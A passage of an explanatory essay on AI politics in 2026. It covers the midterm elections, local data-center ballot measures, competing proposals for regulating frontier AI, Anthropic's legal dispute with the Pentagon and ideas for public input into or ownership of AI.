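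The national swing between parties also makes it hard to attribute wins to the spending or the issue. Public First offers a rough test because it backed candidates from both parties who shared its interest in AI safety. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If voters had mainly rewarded support for AI safety, more of the Republicans should have won, so party explains these results much more easily.

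The Democrats' victories also don't necessarily show that concern about AI swayed voters. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a House seat in San Francisco. His election puts an experienced AI legislator in Congress, but it is poor evidence that AI laws win elections, because almost any Democrat could expect to beat a Republican there.

A better test would compare the candidates Public First supported with others from the same party in similar districts. Suppose Democrats in close districts gained an average of eight points since the last election. If a Democrat supported by Public First also gained eight points and won, there would be no sign that the group's support helped. If several such candidates gained 11 points, the money or the issue might have added about three points. Even then, the group might have picked stronger candidates.

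### Did AI change how people voted?

Exit polls are the best evidence that concern about AI affected the 2026 elections. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. CBS News also found, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

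Other polls suggested AI hardly mattered to voters. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal surveyed people after the election, said that among the things that drove their votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

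These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The exit polls overstate how decisive AI was, because many of the 56% would have voted the same way without it. The single-issue polls probably understate its influence. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, so some people who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of data centers.

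People who cared about AI did not all vote the same way. CBS found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. Caring about an issue may not change someone's vote if both candidates take the same position on it or if another issue matters more to that person.

Democrats may not have had a clear advantage on AI to begin with. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a September New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more to handle the issue. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that after the election, a Hart Research exit poll found Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power commissioned that poll. The two polls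 also asked about different subjects, so Democrats could have been ahead on data centers while voters trusted Republicans more on AI in general.

Democrats thought concern about AI would help them. Candidates in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). But *Reason* notes that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the message.

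Two governors' races suggest that a candidate's position on data centers might matter little. Mills reports that Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

The economy explains the Democratic wave better than concern about AI does. In NBC's exit polls, voters named the economy as their main concern and preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). CBS News also concluded that economic issues had hurt Republicans. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

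A small effect could still have mattered in close races. If one voter in a hundred switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the gap between the candidates would change by two points. That could flip a few House seats, but not more than 40. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) also argues that AI probably touched on issues that did determine votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. That is plausible, but no poll so far separates AI's contribution from the rest of that anger.

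### What people voted for when data centers were on the ballot

Local ballot measures give much clearer evidence, because people voted on data centers directly. On November 3, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 27 measures against data centers passed and 13 in favor of them failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

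The measures varied a lot in strength. Five banned data centers completely and 12 banned them in part, usually by size. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were on nonbinding questions. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how united Americans are, because people are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where a developer has already proposed something unpopular. But CBS found that large majorities nationwide opposed local data centers. According to Mills, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that places that passed restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

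*Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes these votes as a fight against "tech oligarchs," and some voters surely saw them that way. Persily connects the frustration to longstanding distrust of large technology companies, and Buchanan said some people in his focus groups wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance. In Perry, Ohio, voters required developers seeking certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees, which suggests that voters did not want to rely on a company's promises.

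People had plenty of reasons to vote against a data center without thinking about Altman or Zuckerberg. They told reporters they were worried about water, electricity, noise and land. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. The owner of a proposed data center may not be an AI company. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected terms for negotiations with EdgeConneX, a developer little known outside the industry.

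The measures were therefore mainly votes on what companies may build nearby, and only indirectly on who runs those companies. They can still hurt AI executives' plans. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors about short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included opposition to data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

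A town that bans a data center sets the company back, but the ban does not require the chief executive to explain anything, and the company can build elsewhere. Voters who wanted safer models or more honest leaders had no ballot measure on either issue.

### What the new Congress plans to do

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim reports that they have repeatedly called AI a top priority. They can act fastest through committees, which can question executives and demand company records without the president's approval. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. Congress could use hearings to make AI company leaders testify under oath about what they knew and when, but it cannot fire them.

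Passing a law will be harder. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. President Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Hashim, a journalist, still expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models, but party leaders have not promised one.

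The clearest proposal so far is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, the bill on audits and incident reports that she and a Republican colleague introduced in July. The revision lets states keep stricter rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Democrats may have trouble agreeing on anything much stronger. Irwin and colleagues expect them to divide over AI because their new members range from moderates in conservative states to people much further left. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the Newsweek webinar that banning data centers nationally would be a mistake because some places want the investment. He also admitted that the party does not yet have good answers for workers who fear losing their jobs to AI.

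The super PACs will still be active when these members run again. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign and says it is committed to several more elections. Brad Carson of Public First said after the results that "we showed our might."

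## Should government have the final say over AI companies?

The federal government can already overrule an AI company, and it overruled Anthropic twice in 2026. It barred the company's models from military systems after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on their use, and it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, yet about four in ten trust neither party to handle it. So people who agree that AI companies shouldn't police themselves still disagree about how much power the government should have.

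### A federal power to block models

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress for a law that could stop his own company from training a model. He wants the government to be able to slow the leading companies down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

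Under his plan, a company would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when it began training the model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, and whether people might lose control of it. If a model reached a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, an agency could block its release or even its training. Parekh considers this close to a license to train AI. The proposed ban on superintelligence would go further.

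Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would give people time to examine the new model. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but Parekh notes that it lasts only 14 days. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a startup.

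Congress could exempt small developers, as California and New York mostly do. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those anyone can download and modify. An exemption would protect startups but leave that danger in place.

Amodei's views on other laws fit poorly with Sacks's charge. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that fails to take reasonable care should be liable even if it followed the rules.

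Some people who want strict regulation also suspect that AI companies would control their overseers. In September, Amodei proposed that companies voluntarily admit outside evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that evaluators without government authority end up serving the industry. He argued that evaluators paid as much as Anthropic's engineers would be getting their money from people invested in Anthropic, while those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

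The November plan partly answers Karpf's objection, because companies would have to be evaluated and an agency could act on the findings. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who hired and paid them. Amodei compares them to bank examiners, who work for public agencies and whom a bank cannot fire.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Congress had passed nothing by early December, eleven weeks after his first call for a slowdown.

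### Limits that companies agree among themselves

Hours after Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

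They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could keep its models' measured capability under the limit while they became more dangerous.

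Enforcement is a bigger problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost." But if four companies slowed down and a fifth secretly carried on, the fifth would gain because the others had kept their word. Agreements among competitors to hold back products can also break antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's permission.

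The main advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed, since companies do not have to wait for Congress. They signed one at the White House on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the one-page document only "a start." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

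| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would set limits | Congress and a federal agency | The companies, by agreement | Each company |
| Who would check | Agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | Not stated | Outside evaluators and company boards |
| If a company disobeyed | The agency could block training or release | Not stated | No legal penalty |

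### Would strict rules help China?

People who share Trump's worry about China argue that audits and waiting periods would delay American companies but not their Chinese competitors. If the most capable AI brings military superiority, the United States might not be able to recover from falling behind.

The size of the American lead matters a lot. If the lead is six months and developers must wait 90 days before using each new American model to help build the next, two waits could use up the whole lead. That is the worst case, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

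Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain it. Amodei wants to keep strict controls on exports of advanced chips, which Chinese companies need to train competitive models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed him on this all year, and Nvidia would sell more chips under looser controls. Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety, and he has praised the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

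His answer holds only if the lead is as comfortable as he believes and the export controls work. But the Trump administration has not always put having the best AI first either. It removed a leading American model from its military systems over a disagreement about contract terms.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

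In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the language, and that Anthropic refused on February 26. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Amodei wanted assurances about only two uses, but the government rejected any restrictions.

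Trump and Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later an official ordered the company's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

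A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger national security. Anthropic's lawyer said officials typically reserve it for companies from countries the United States considers adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, so the company challenged them in two courts.

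Anthropic did better in San Francisco. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation, rejecting the "Orwellian notion" behind it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic and set that designation aside. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

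The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed the military's needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," the government technology publication MeriTalk reported. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

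The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could matter to other AI companies, because they can also change how their models behave.

The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not formally contradict each other. One designation is void, and the other still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and no decision had emerged by early December. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

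### Who represented the public?

Hegseth answers to an elected president and to Congress, which can question him and cut his budget, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If AI companies could choose which lawful military operations to support, the country's defense would depend partly on the opinions of a few executives. Another company's leaders might have much worse judgment than Amodei, and the public could not vote them out.

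Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan properly if the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

But "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. Federal agencies can buy some data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a detailed record of someone's life. The Pentagon's main rule requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons is a policy it can change without asking Congress. Anthropic's limits covered gaps that elected lawmakers had left in the law, so the company wasn't defying a decision they had made.

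Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. Thayer accepts that a company may decline to work for the government, and Anthropic's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead. An elected government has the better claim to decide how the military operates, but a much weaker claim to stop unrelated companies from working with a supplier that refused its terms, as Trump and Hegseth tried to do.

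OpenAI's amended contract also weakens the Pentagon's argument that it could not accept any restrictions. The contract includes a limit on surveillance, though that limit may be narrower than Anthropic's.

A person can support Amodei's plan for federal regulation and still oppose what the Pentagon did. The plan would let the government stop companies from doing something dangerous, whereas Hegseth wanted to remove limits on what the government itself could do.

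Polls give only indirect evidence of which side most Americans took. In May, two months after the designation, Morning Consult found that the public trusted the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. The surge in Claude downloads after the deadline is also weak evidence, because people who download a chatbot to support its maker are not a random sample. A fair poll on the dispute would have to describe both positions and include the option that Congress should decide.

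### The June order and the withdrawn models

Officials also acted against Anthropic outside the Pentagon. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Companies are unlikely to treat government requests as optional after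 seeing a competitor lose its best products for 19 days.

This is roughly the power to block models that Amodei wants Congress to create, but no law sets out when officials may use it. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike or give harder reviews to those that have quarreled with the government.

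Some secrecy is reasonable. If testers find that a model can help people break into power plants, publishing the method would increase the danger. The government could still publish its standards, say how many models it has tested or blocked, and give congressional committees the details in private. According to Parekh, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary, secretive decisions. His company has an obvious interest in such a process, but so does anyone who wants to know whether the government is protecting the public or favoring a company it likes.

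### Letting citizens decide directly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Supporters think assemblies suit AI policy because the members do not need campaign donations or own AI companies. Members also learn much more about the subject than someone who answers a telephone poll.

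In one of several related experiments by AI companies, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a set of principles and trained a small experimental model on them. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests.

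In 2024, Anthropic added one of the public's principles to its own rules for its Claude 3 models, about being understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. That was a real change, but the company alone decided which of the public's ideas to use.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of involving the public. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then made some changes to its published rules in response but declined others. Meta worked with Stanford University in 2023 on a forum in which 1,545 people from four countries discussed AI chatbots, but Meta did not have to follow their advice.

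All three companies mainly asked participants how chatbots should behave. They did not ask whether to release a dangerous model, sign a military contract or keep the chief executive, and participants could not have enforced their answers.

A company that designs its own check can set a threshold that the public has almost no chance of meeting. From 2009, Facebook (now Meta) let users overturn some policy changes by vote if at least 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 88% of the roughly 670,000 people who voted wanted to keep this system. But Facebook had about a billion users, so the vote needed about 300 million participants to count, and the company abolished the system.

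Assemblies have more influence when a government commits to responding. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters supported repeal the next year. Belgium tried a panel of 60 randomly selected residents on AI in 2024, but its advice was not binding.

Critics usually object that a few dozen amateurs cannot settle technical questions, and that whoever picks the experts can steer the members. Assemblies are also slow, while a company may have to decide about a model within days. Supporters can reply that juries decide difficult cases after hearing experts from both sides, and that an assembly need not judge every model. It could recommend which military uses to prohibit, or how much risk is acceptable, and leave the testing to specialists. Congress would still have to turn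 the assembly's recommendations into law.

### Public ownership

Public ownership could mean buying shares in AI companies or building AI with public money. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argues for publicly developed models as a counterweight to corporate ones. If a public model were good enough, people who distrusted the companies could use it instead.

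In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose data, code and training methods anyone can inspect. Few models are this open, but Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial ones. Matching them would take much more public investment, and a government might then face the same pressure to hurry that companies do.

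A government that buys shares in a company may not gain control of it. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. At Anthropic, a government that bought a tenth of the public class of shares would get about 5% of the general vote and no say over the four directors whom the trust elects.

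A government with a controlling stake in an AI company would profit from the business it was supposed to regulate, and officials might be reluctant to block a model that was earning money for the Treasury. They could also use the company's AI for surveillance, with no independent supplier to object. An independent public fund could hold the shares instead and be legally required to publish its votes, but the public would then have to trust the people who ran the fund.
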